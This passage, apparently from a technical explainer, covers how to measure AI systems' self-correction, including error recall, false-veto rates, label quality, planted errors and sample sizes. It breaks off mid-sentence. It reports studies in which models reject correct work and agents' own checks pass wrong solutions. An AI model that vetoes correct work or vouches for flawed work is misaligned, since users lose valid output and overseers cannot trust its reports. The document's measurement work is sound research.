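# Measuring how well AI systems detect and correct their own errors without rejecting correct work

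## What is measured and the terms used

In AI research, self-correction means having a system check its own output and replace it if it finds an error. The system is usually a language model (a program that generates text) or an agent (a language model that can also run commands and use other software). The output may be an answer to a question, a piece of code or a finished task. Developers add this step hoping to catch mistakes before they reach a user. Self-correction fails when the system misses an error, notices an error but does not fix it, or rejects a correct answer.

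The system produces a first output, then judges it in a self-check. A veto is a verdict that the output is wrong and should be blocked or revised, and a pass is a favourable verdict. After a veto, the system attempts a revision. The final output is whatever stands at the end. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2024, divides the process similarly into initial response, feedback and refinement. It also describes "direct refinement", in which a model rewrites its response without first producing feedback on it. An evaluator can score the revisions of such a system but not its self-check, because the system gives no verdicts.

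Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. The self-check vetoes 120 of the wrong outputs and 40 of the correct ones. The system revises those 160 and releases the other 840 unchanged. Revision repairs 60 of the 120 wrong outputs and breaks 20 of the 40 correct ones. That leaves 800 + 60 − 20 = 840 correct outputs, so accuracy rises from 80% to 84%.

Very different systems would reach the same 84%. One might veto only 40 outputs, all of them wrong, and repair every one, but miss four out of five errors. Another might veto all 200 wrong outputs along with 160 correct ones, then repair 100 of the wrong ones and introduce errors into 60 of the correct ones. A developer who sees only the final accuracy cannot tell whether to improve the check or the revision.

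Published results can leave the same ambiguity. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, reexamined a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 grade-school mathematics problems. The number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so the totals are consistent with the model fixing none of them and breaking eight correct ones, or fixing all nine and breaking seventeen.

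### Correct or wrong, passed or vetoed

Two tables are enough to distinguish the types of failure. One compares the self-check's verdict on each first output with whether that output is actually correct. To fill it in, an evaluator scores every first output against an independent standard, such as a reference answer or a set of tests.

| First output | Vetoed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
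| Correct | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Baseline accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct before any self-check or revision. The other measures depend on whether one reads the table by row or by column.

| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | Correct first outputs ÷ all first outputs | 800/1,000 = 80% |
| Error recall | Wrong outputs vetoed ÷ all wrong outputs | 120/200 = 60% |
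| False-veto rate | Correct outputs vetoed ÷ all correct outputs | 40/800 = 5% |
| Veto precision | Wrong outputs vetoed ÷ all vetoed outputs | 120/160 = 75% |
| Pass reliability | Correct outputs passed ÷ all passed outputs | 760/840 = 90.5% |

The share of correct outputs that are vetoed can differ greatly from the share of vetoes that fall on correct work. In the example, the false-veto rate is only 5%, but a quarter of all vetoes fall on correct work because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by four to one.

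Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, a study of ten agents that solve tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They took the first complete solution in each run, rebuilt it in a fresh environment, scored it with the official evaluator and compared the score with the result of the agent's own checks. When the checks reported an error, there was one 92.65% of the time on average. But the checks caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. Pass reliability was 51.52%, so a solution that passed was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, although the same checks passed 90.25% of the correct solutions.

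Some cases do not fit into the four cells. Luo and colleagues keep a separate verdict, "unresolved", for checks that crash, time out or break off early. These made up under 1% of attempts in their data, but counting them as passes would treat a check that did not finish as a favourable verdict.

A verifier can reject a wrong solution for a reason unrelated to the actual error, which *When Verification Fails* (2026) calls a "lucky catch". In one test on 198 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the verifier rejected 75 wrong solutions but gave a valid reason for only 19 of them. Error recall counts all 75 as caught. This is fair if the system only has to block the wrong output, but it somewhat overstates the system's ability if it must use its own diagnosis to write a better one.

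### Correct or wrong, before and after revision

The other table leaves the verdicts out and compares the state of each output before and after.

| First output | Correct after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Correct | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 outputs that stay wrong, the self-check passed 80 and revision failed to repair 60. According to Reitich, a table of this kind must follow the same items through both stages, for one specified operation, and apply the same test of success each time. A self-check verdict of "correct" cannot be counted as success at the later stage, because it records a judgement about the output, not whether the output is actually correct.

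| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | Wrong outputs made correct ÷ all initially wrong outputs | 60/200 = 30% |
| Corruption rate | Correct outputs made wrong ÷ all initially correct outputs | 20/800 = 2.5% |
| Repair rate | Wrong, vetoed outputs made correct ÷ all wrong, vetoed outputs | 60/120 = 50% |
| Damage rate | Correct, vetoed outputs made wrong ÷ all correct, vetoed outputs | 20/40 = 50% |

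The correction and corruption rates describe the whole process, while the repair and damage rates describe only revision. Computing the repair and damage rates requires both the verdicts and the later outcomes. In the example, the correction rate is the error recall times the repair rate (60% × 50% = 30%), and the corruption rate is the false-veto rate times the damage rate (5% × 50% = 2.5%).

These products hold only if the system leaves every passed output unchanged, and systems sometimes change them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer factual questions, judge each answer, and then answer again regardless of the judgement. The model changed 27% of the wrong answers it had just judged correct. Evaluators of such a procedure therefore have to count changes to passed outputs too.

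*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) used independent prompts to test detection and correction on 500 mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, which was possible only because the two steps were independent. A system that revises only the answers it vetoes could not correct more errors than it detected. Both models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that one ability cannot serve as a proxy for the other.

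Accuracy can rise substantially even when the corruption rate is high. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) reports that revision corrected 381 of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems and made 44 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. Only 230 answers were correct before revision, so the corruption rate was 19.1%. How much such a rate lowers accuracy depends on baseline accuracy. An exact identity relates the change in accuracy to baseline accuracy and the two rates.

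### Confidence, planted errors and gates

A self-check may give a degree of confidence instead of a simple verdict, and that confidence can be assessed for both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers, so about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) illustrates the difference with someone who assigns 100% to every correct response and 99% to every wrong one, which gives perfect discrimination but very poor calibration.

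A planted error is one the experimenter inserts into an output, rather than one the system made itself. Planting lets the experimenter control the number and kind of errors, but a system may be better or worse at detecting planted errors than its own.

A gate is a rule for deciding, based on the self-check, whether to release, block or revise an output. Zhang uses the word more narrowly, for a rule for deciding from the first answer whether to attempt a revision. Zhang uses "acceptance policy" for a rule that chooses between the first answer and a revision that has already been generated. An acceptance policy may choose just as well as a gate, but it doesn't save any of the computation needed for revising.

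### Conflicting names

The false-veto rate goes by several names in the literature. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) call it the false-alarm rate, which they define as how often a model reports an error in a worked solution that human annotators found correct. They note that each false alarm wastes a repair cycle on a correct solution. They also insist that the rate be read alongside the detection rate on wrong solutions, because a model can lower its false-alarm rate by flagging fewer solutions overall, whether right or wrong.

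*VerifierBench* (2026) uses "false rejection" to mean that correct work fails a checking program written by a model. In one batch of 222 such programs, between 68 and 75 (depending on the condition) rejected every test case, and those programs produced over 93% of the false rejections. An average rate can therefore hide the fact that a minority of the programs are useless while most are mostly sound.

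"False positive" and "false negative" can have opposite meanings in different papers, because "positive" can mean either that the check found an error or that it accepted the answer. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, and Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the rejection of a valid solution a false negative. *When Verification Fails* calls it a false positive.

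| Outcome | If finding an error is "positive" | If accepting an answer is "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, vetoed | Hit, true positive | Correct rejection, true negative |
| Wrong, passed | Miss, false negative | False alarm, false positive |
| Correct, vetoed | False alarm, false positive | Miss, false negative |
| Correct, passed | Correct rejection, true negative | Hit, true positive |

The right-hand convention is common in work that borrows from signal detection theory, the statistical study of how observers tell signal from noise. Kumaran and colleagues use this convention. Their model endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so in their terms the false-alarm rate is 68%. The false-veto rate is 2%, and error recall is 32%. A reader who mistook the 68% for the share of correct answers rejected would conclude that the model objects too often, when in fact it accepts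 most of its wrong answers.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) applies the same convention to confidence scores, counting wrong answers that score above a cut-off as false alarms. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, also defines the true positive rate as the share of correct responses that a verifier accepts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a true positive rate of 92.86% on its own responses, or a false-veto rate of about 7%.

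The meanings of "precision" and "recall" shift in the same way. *LUMOS* (2026) lists all four outcomes of a model's judgement on multiple-choice answers and summarises them with these two measures, among others. Lu and colleagues define precision as the share of accepted solutions that are correct, which is pass reliability, not veto precision. In the running example, pass reliability is 90.5% and veto precision is 75%. It is safest to identify a measure by its denominator rather than its label.

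Names for revision outcomes also vary, though this variation is less likely to mislead. Zhang calls the corruption rate HarmRate and the correction rate RecoveryRate. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) pairs a recovery rate with a retention rate, the share of correct answers that revision preserves. Retention is one minus the corruption rate, or 97.5% in the example.

### Unaided and feedback-assisted correction

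These numbers mean little unless the reader knows what information the system had when it made the correction. In unaided correction, which most papers call intrinsic, the same model reviews its output without new information. In feedback-assisted correction, it also receives outside information, such as the result of running its code or a page from a search engine. Kamoi and colleagues drew this distinction and separated out a further case, in which the feedback relies on the true answer. They regard such "oracle" methods as unrealistic because a deployed system does not have that answer.

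The 2024 survey found that no study had shown successful self-correction from prompting alone in general tasks, except for a few unusually favourable ones. It also found that correction worked well with reliable external feedback, and that large-scale training for self-correction could help. The conclusion about prompting is now out of date, since Kumaran and colleagues measured an unaided gain from 75.5% to 79.2% on factual questions. But unaided correction does not always help. Zhang found that it lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

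The same model can get different results depending on what checks its answers. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. A single attempt succeeded on 16% of problems. When GPT-4 checked its own colourings and tried again, success fell to 2%. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. When a simple program checked the colourings properly and reported only whether they were right or wrong, success rose to 38%.

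Oracle feedback is still useful in experiments. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tells the model whether its answer was wrong without revealing the right one, so any remaining failure is one of correction, not detection. The result still needs a baseline, because a model that drops its rejected answer on a four-option question and guesses among the rest will be right a third of the time.

Outside information can also make a model's answers less accurate. Reitich had the model Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems again after giving it worked solutions by another model, Mistral. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 correct answers to wrong ones.

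Agents that write and run their own tests fall in between. The test results are real outside evidence, but the agent chose what to test, and if it misunderstood a requirement while writing the code, its tests may omit that requirement too.

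## Collecting outputs, labelling them and choosing the errors

To fill in either table, an evaluator has to save each first output before the self-check begins, then label it correct or wrong. Many systems write, check and rewrite in a single run. If the evaluator keeps only the last version, an error that the system caught and fixed looks the same as one it never made.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) separated answering from checking in *Verification Mirage*, a study of questions about medical images. They had a vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text) answer each question, and they stored the answer. They then gave the same model the image, the question and the stored answer in a new conversation and asked whether the answer was correct. They never gave the model the reference answer.

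Models generate text partly at random, so a model that gets a task wrong on one run can get it right on the next. The label therefore applies only to the saved output.

The evaluator should run the check in the same conversation or a new one, whichever the deployed system uses. A model that can see its earlier reasoning might repeat it or might spot the error in it, so a rate measured in one setting may not hold in the other. An agent's output consists of changed files and other effects, which the evaluator must be able to restore to label the output.

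### Where the labels come from

Reference answers are the simplest standard when the output is a number or a multiple-choice letter, provided the scoring program can find the answer in the text. Free text also needs a rule for deciding whether two wordings mean the same thing. Jin and colleagues used a language model for this. It was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the image, the verdict or the name of the model that had answered. They ran it only after collecting all the verdicts. An expert then judged 100 of the answers without seeing its labels, and agreed with it on 98. With only 100 answers checked, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%.

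Code usually gets its labels from tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the method for SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in software projects on GitHub. A fix counts as correct only if it passes two groups of tests. The first group fails before the fix and checks that the fix solves the problem. The second group passes before the fix and checks that the fix broke nothing else. These labels can be wrong, because tests that check too little will pass faulty code and tests that demand one particular solution will fail good code.

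When an output has no reference answer or test, experts have to read it. They should not know the self-check's result, because a reviewer who knows that the system flagged an error will look harder for one. Having two experts label some of the same outputs gives a rough idea of how often either is wrong.

The labels must not depend on the self-check. If the model that checks the outputs also labels them, it will tend to label the errors it misses as correct, and they will be counted as correct outputs that the check was right to pass. Measured error recall could then approach 100% however poor the check is. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves a related result for software checked by tests. Some evaluators insert a defect and discard it as harmless if no test fails, which means they will always measure a miss rate of zero.

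### What label mistakes do to the rates

Suppose that 2% of the 800 outputs labelled correct in the running example, or 16 outputs, are actually wrong. If the self-check vetoes these at the same 60% rate as other errors, about 10 of the 40 apparent false vetoes are justified. Only about 30 vetoes then fall on the 784 truly correct outputs, so the false-veto rate drops from 5% to about 3.9%, and veto precision rises from 75% to 81%.

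The measured rate is a weighted average. If *m* is the share of outputs labelled correct that are really wrong, then

measured false-veto rate = (1 − *m*) × true false-veto rate + *m* × error recall on the mislabelled outputs.

Here 5% = 0.98 × 3.9% + 0.02 × 60%. The 60% is an assumption, and errors the labeller missed may also be harder than average for the self-check to catch. The true false-veto rate would be 5.1% if the check caught none of the 16 and 3.1% if it caught all of them.

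The same formula sets a minimum for the measured false-veto rate. With these labels, even a perfect self-check, which vetoes every error and no correct output, would show a false-veto rate of 2%. An evaluator who wants to demonstrate a lower rate needs better labels.

An expert needs to recheck both the 40 apparent false vetoes and a random sample of the outputs that the self-check passed. Rechecking only the vetoes takes little work, but it is one-sided. The expert would move about 10 outputs from "correct" to "wrong", all of them caught by the self-check, and would never see the 6 mislabelled outputs that it passed. Error recall would then appear to rise from 60% to 62% when it had not changed.

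The opposite mistake, labelling correct work as wrong, mainly affects error recall. If 20 of the 200 outputs labelled wrong are actually correct, a self-check with a 5% false-veto rate vetoes one of them and passes the other 19, which the evaluator counts as missed errors. The evaluator then reports that the check caught 120 of 200 errors, or 60%, when it actually caught 119 of 180, or 66%.

Flawed tests can label correct work as wrong, even in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench from which OpenAI had tried to remove impossible tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading model had failed about 19% of the tasks.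 A flawed test does not reject every correct solution, so subtracting 16% from 19% would not give the model's true failure rate. But many of the failures recorded for a strong model may be correct work, and a self-check that rightly passed that work would appear to have missed errors.

The 59.4% does not apply to the rest of the benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed, and tasks with faulty tests are likely to be among them.

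### Own, planted and other models' errors

The system's own errors are the best test of a self-check, because those are the errors it has to detect in use, but they are slow to collect from an accurate system. They differ from errors in general because the gap in knowledge that caused an error can also prevent the check from detecting it.

Planting errors gives the evaluator control over them and also settles their labels. To test programs that check agents' work, Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged finished work in prescribed ways. The type of edit determined the label before any check ran, so nobody had to decide afterwards whether the result was wrong. They also prevented the code that made the edits from consulting the checks. They argue that if the author of a check also writes the defects for testing it, the test measures only whether the author is consistent.

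Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models begin solving a mathematics problem and stopped each after 100 tokens (fewer than 100 words) in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. A separate model, Llama 3.1 405B, then altered a step, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. Each original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

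Without the alteration, all seven models scored between 88% and 96% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With the alteration, the three smallest models reached the right answer 9% to 12% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 43% of the time, and R1 89% of the time. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

The model under test wrote most of the text, but the error was planted. Silver and colleagues warn that this may have made recovery artificially easy. They suggest planting wrong steps to which the model assigns high probability, since these would be closer to its natural mistakes. They could not do this because they did not have access to the model's internal probabilities.

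Errors from other models occur naturally, and evaluators can collect them in bulk, but they come in another model's style. Silver and colleagues repeated the test with openings written by a different model. This made little difference for most of the seven models. But the reasoning model QwQ recovered in only 24% of cases on GSM8K, compared with 66% when it continued from its own writing. It seemed to start checking its work only when the text resembled its own.

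### Self-Correction Bench

When a model does not correct an error, it may be unable to recognise the error, or it may be able to but fail to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by placing the same error either in the user's message, which the model answers, or in the model's own reply, which the model continues. The question and the wording of the error are the same in both conditions.

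Tsui counts how often the model ends with the right answer in each condition and defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, reached the right answer on 97.4% of grade-school problems when the error was in the user's message and on 65.5% when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot on those problems was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or 33%.

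The benchmark has three sets of items: 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3; 1,313 grade-school problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error; and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had actually made. Across 14 openly available models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. A language model graded the final answers, and on a sample of 238 it agreed with two graders from other developers 95% of the time. This supports the labels less strongly than agreement with an expert would, since models can share mistakes.

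A ratio also doesn't show the accuracies used to calculate it. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 18% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 2% when it was in the model's own reply. That gives a blind spot of 89%, but the model failed on most of these problems in both conditions.

Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui concludes that the ability to correct was present but inactive, which seems right for these items. But every item contains an error, so the benchmark cannot measure whether "Wait" also raises the false-veto rate by leading models to abandon correct answers.

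Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. A version of Llama 70B trained on R1's reasoning did slightly better with grade-school errors in its own reply (91.6%) than with the same errors in the user's message (88.9%). Most leading models now have reasoning training, so the 64.5% figure is a poor guide to them.

Silver and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion than Tsui from a similar set-up and similar results. They stress that models without reasoning training recover from errors unprompted, and more often than earlier research had suggested. Their five models of this type recovered on GSM8K 23% of the time on average, and Tsui's models reached the right answer on 18% of the grade-school problems when the error was in their own reply. The difference is mostly that Silver and colleagues compare these low figures with earlier claims that models can hardly correct themselves at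 all, whereas Tsui compares them with how well the same models do when the error appears to be someone else's.

Neither figure measures how often a model catches errors it made naturally. Tsui also tested natural errors, using three small models. The blind-spot formula does not work here because the test uses only errors the model left uncorrected in its own reply, so its accuracy in that condition is zero by definition. Tsui therefore presented the errors as the user's and counted how many the model corrected. The models corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Tsui treats this share as a lower bound on the errors a model had the knowledge to catch. Tsui also accepts that the 64.5% figure reflects the controlled design and does not estimate how often deployed models fail to correct themselves.

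When the error was in the user's message, Llama 3.1 8B solved 65% of the grade-school problems with planted errors. It corrected only 12% of its own errors, even after Tsui excluded the olympiad-level problems. Part of the gap must come from difficulty, because a model's own errors occur on problems it has already failed. But those are the problems a self-check has to handle. An evaluator who reported recall on planted errors as the system's recall would probably overstate it greatly.

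### Medical image questions

Jin and colleagues make the most direct comparison of how models judge their own errors and those of others. They tested six open vision-language models, none of them large, on five sets of medical image questions. On average, the self-check passed 71.0% of the wrong answers, so error recall was 29%. Kumaran and colleagues found almost the same share for Gemma 3 27B on factual questions.

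In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, the self-check was more likely to pass a wrong answer than to veto a correct one. On one set, PMC-VQA, it passed 72% of the wrong answers and 85% of the correct ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was right. Phi-4-Multimodal was an extreme case. Jin and colleagues took 68 yes-or-no questions on which it had accepted one answer and offered it the opposite answer, which it also accepted in 63 cases.

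A model that accepts nearly every answer will accept its own errors too. To test whether models favour their own errors, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer that any of them had given, without saying which model it came from. This gave 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers. To isolate the effect of a model judging its own error, they used a statistical analysis that accounted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how plausible each model's errors are to all the models.

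All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The odds of acceptance (the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection) were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high for their own errors. If a model accepts 60% of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean it accepts 78% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 would mean it accepts 93%.

Jin and colleagues used 1,200 answers to test whether the models prefer their own answers regardless of correctness. All six models again judged the answers, half of which were correct. The models favoured their own correct answers by 5 to 14 percentage points. On average they favoured their own wrong answers by a further 7.09 points, with a 95% interval of 2.21 to 11.97. This is much weaker evidence than the main result, because two of the six models favoured their own correct answers more than their wrong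 ones, and no single model showed a significant difference in odds once the researchers corrected for running six tests.

These models passed their own outputs more readily than other models' outputs, whether the outputs were right or wrong. So under either explanation, an evaluator who tested the models' self-checks on other models' outputs would overstate both error recall and the false-veto rate.

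Another experiment suggests why models have trouble catching their own errors. The models were given 1,503 questions they had answered wrongly and answered them again without seeing their first answers. Only 8.3% of the new answers were correct, and 75.7% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. Relabelling changed only five of the original answers from wrong to correct, so bad labels do not explain this result. A self-check that just solves the problem again will miss most errors of this kind.

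Jin and colleagues then tried a longer check called MirageCheck. When the self-check accepts an answer, the model produces a rival answer and identifies a visible feature that would decide between the two. It looks for that feature in the image without seeing either answer before choosing one. On PMC-VQA, this raised error recall from 28% to 60%, but it also raised the false-veto rate from 15% to 31%. Vetoing the same number of accepted answers at random would have raised recall only to 34%, with a false-veto rate of 23%, so the improvement did not come only from vetoing more answers. In a separate test where the models revised their answers over five rounds of feedback, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the ordinary self-check and stayed at 41.3% with MirageCheck.

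The figures may not apply far beyond this setting. In a smaller comparison, five models passed wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images than on medical ones. Larger models may also behave differently.

### How many outputs to collect

Error recall is measured only on wrong outputs, and an accurate system produces few of them. At 95% accuracy, 1,000 tasks yield 50 errors. If the self-check catches 30 of them, measured recall is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 46% to 72%.

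| Baseline accuracy | Errors in 1,000 tasks | 95% interval around a measured recall of 60% | Tasks needed for about ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 53% to 67% | 1,850 |
| 95% | 50 | 46% to 72% | 7,400 |
| 99% | 10 | 31% to 83% | 36,900 |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small samples than the usual plus-or-minus calculation. They cover only chance variation, so mistakes in the labels add further uncertainty.

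Evaluators can get more errors by choosing harder tasks, or by testing equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, as Jin and colleagues did in their 1,200-answer experiment. Error recall and the false-veto rate can stay the same, since each describes only one row of the table, although harder tasks may also bring different kinds of error. Veto precision and pass reliability will change because they depend on the proportion of outputs that are wrong. With 500 correct and 500 wrong outputs, the self-check in the running example would make 300 good vetoes and 25 false ones, giving a veto precision of 92%, compared with 75% in normal use.

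The false-veto rate is measured on correct outputs, which are usually plentiful. In the running example, 40 false vetoes in 800 correct outputs give an interval of 3.7% to 6.7%. As a rule of thumb, if there are no false vetoes in a sample, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by the number of correct outputs. For 300 correct outputs, that is 1%. At that rate, a sample of 300 would contain no false vetoes about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

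Even that limit holds only for outputs like those in the sample. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checking programs, the programs missed none of 209 planted defects, which by Wilson's formula puts the miss rate at no more than 1.8%. The same programs, left unchanged, then missed 23.3% of planted defects of a new kind. The first set of defects had guided the repairs, so the first result mostly showed that the repairs worked on that set. An evaluator should withhold some kinds of error until the self-check is final.

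Running each task several times can produce more errors, but repeated samples of one task are not independent. A model that misreads a question once will often misread it again, and its self-check will often miss the error each time. In the extreme case, ten copies of one error give the evaluator no more information than one copy.

Statisticians estimate the loss of information with a "design effect", 1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*, where *k* is the number of errors per task and *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts on the same task. Suppose the 50 errors come from 10 tasks, five from each, and *ρ* is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 50 errors give about as much information as 17 independent ones. The confidence interval around a recall of 60% widens from 46–72% to about 37–79%.

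Evaluators can allow for this by treating the task as the unit of analysis. One method, the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly draws whole tasks at random, with all their samples, and records how much the result varies. The same problem arises when different questions share material, so Jin and colleagues grouped their data by image. In one test, they examined whether marking the relevant part of the image helped the self-check tell correct answers from wrong ones. The test had 194 pairs of model and question but only 42 images, and the interval for the effect ran from 8 percentage points worse to 11 points better.

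## Counting caught errors and wrongly rejected answers

Once the evaluator has saved and labelled the first outputs, the system must give a verdict on each one. How the evaluator asks for this verdict can greatly change the result. In one test, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, but 73% of the same programs when it also had to explain and fix whatever it rejected.

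### Ways to obtain a verdict

A yes-or-no question, such as "Does the code meet the requirement?", gives a verdict that can go straight into the table. But a model may favour one answer regardless of the output being checked. An evaluator can test for this by also asking the opposite question, "Does the code contain an error?" A model that answers yes to both questions about the same program has contradicted itself. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared variants of a prompt for verifying a model's own answers and found that the wording mattered in some settings, especially on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. It tested too few variants to show which kind of wording is safest.

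A written critique can guide the revision, and it lets the evaluator check whether a rejection had a valid reason. But asking a model to list faults suggests that there are some. Critiques are also harder to count as acceptances or rejections, because a model may call an answer correct and still suggest five improvements. If the evaluator also requires an explicit verdict, they don't have to infer one from the critique.

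With a keep-or-change instruction, the model sees its answer again and either repeats or replaces it, and the evaluator counts a replacement as a veto. This mixes the verdict with the revision. If a model doubts its answer, works through the problem again and reaches the same result, it will appear to have accepted the original answer. When a task has many acceptable answers, a model can also replace one it considers acceptable, and the evaluator will count that as a veto. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to a group of target words. Given the chance to revise, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, so an evaluator could learn almost nothing from the changes about which clues were bad. Its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

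Comparing only whether the answers were right before and after also loses information. If a question has one correct answer, any change to a correct answer is recorded as a change from right to wrong. But when a model replaces one wrong answer with another, the evaluator records "wrong" both times and misses the change. To calculate error recall from changes, the evaluator has to compare the answers themselves.

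Agents can also write tests and run them on their work. The verdict is then based on how the program behaves, but the tests may check for things that the task does not require, or crash before producing a result.

Whichever method the evaluator uses, the system should record its verdict on the original answer before it attempts a revision. If it gives the verdict afterwards, "the answer is correct" may refer to the new version. The system may also call the original wrong just to be consistent with having replaced it.

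### The four rates and the effect of baseline accuracy

In the running example, error recall (*R*) is 60%, the false-veto rate (*F*) is 5% and baseline accuracy (*a*) is 80%. Veto precision and pass reliability follow from these three:

veto precision = *R*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*R*(1 − *a*) + *Fa*] = 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.04) = 75%

pass reliability = (1 − *F*)*a* ÷ [(1 − *F*)*a* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *a*)] = 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.08) = 90.5%

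Now suppose the developer improves the system until 95% of its first outputs are correct, while *R* and *F* stay the same. Out of 1,000 outputs, the self-check now vetoes 30 wrong ones and, on average, 47.5 correct ones. Veto precision falls to 38.7%, so most vetoes are mistakes. Pass reliability rises to 97.8%.

| Baseline accuracy | Wrong outputs vetoed per 1,000 | Correct outputs vetoed per 1,000 | Veto precision | Pass reliability |
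|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 25 | 92.3% | 70.4% |
| 80% | 120 | 40 | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 30 | 47.5 | 38.7% | 97.8% |
| 99% | 6 | 49.5 | 10.8% | 99.6% |

This self-check is 12 times as likely to veto a wrong output as a correct one (60% ÷ 5%), so a veto multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by 12. At 80% accuracy, a veto raises those odds from 1:4 to 3:1, but at 95% accuracy it raises them only from 1:19 to 12:19. With these rates, most vetoes reject correct outputs when baseline accuracy is above 92.3%. To keep veto precision at 75% when accuracy is 95%, the developer would have to cut the false-veto rate from 5% to about 1%.

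Pass reliability can look impressive simply because most answers are already correct. At 95% baseline accuracy, a check that passed everything would have a pass reliability of 95%, so this self-check adds only 2.8 points. The share of verdicts that are right is even more misleading. It is 88% in the original example and 93.25% at the higher accuracy, which is worse than the 95% that a check would score by passing everything.

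Evaluators who review only the vetoed outputs can measure veto precision but not the false-veto rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, describes an audit of 226,000 responses that such checkers had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, so veto precision was 61.5%. Calculating the false-veto rate, which is the share of all correct responses that the checkers rejected, would also require the number of correct responses that passed.

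### Sensitivity and criterion

Error recall and the false-veto rate both depend on how readily the system vetoes, but not on baseline accuracy. A system that starts vetoing more readily will catch more errors and reject more correct work, even if it is no better at telling errors from correct work. Signal detection theory measures this ability separately from the readiness to veto. Sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), measures how well the system distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence of an error it needs before it vetoes.

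The theory assumes that every output gives the check some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more on average, but the two groups overlap. The standard version also assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each group, with the same spread. The check vetoes any output whose evidence exceeds a fixed threshold. If a veto of a wrong output counts as a hit and a veto of a correct output as a false alarm, then

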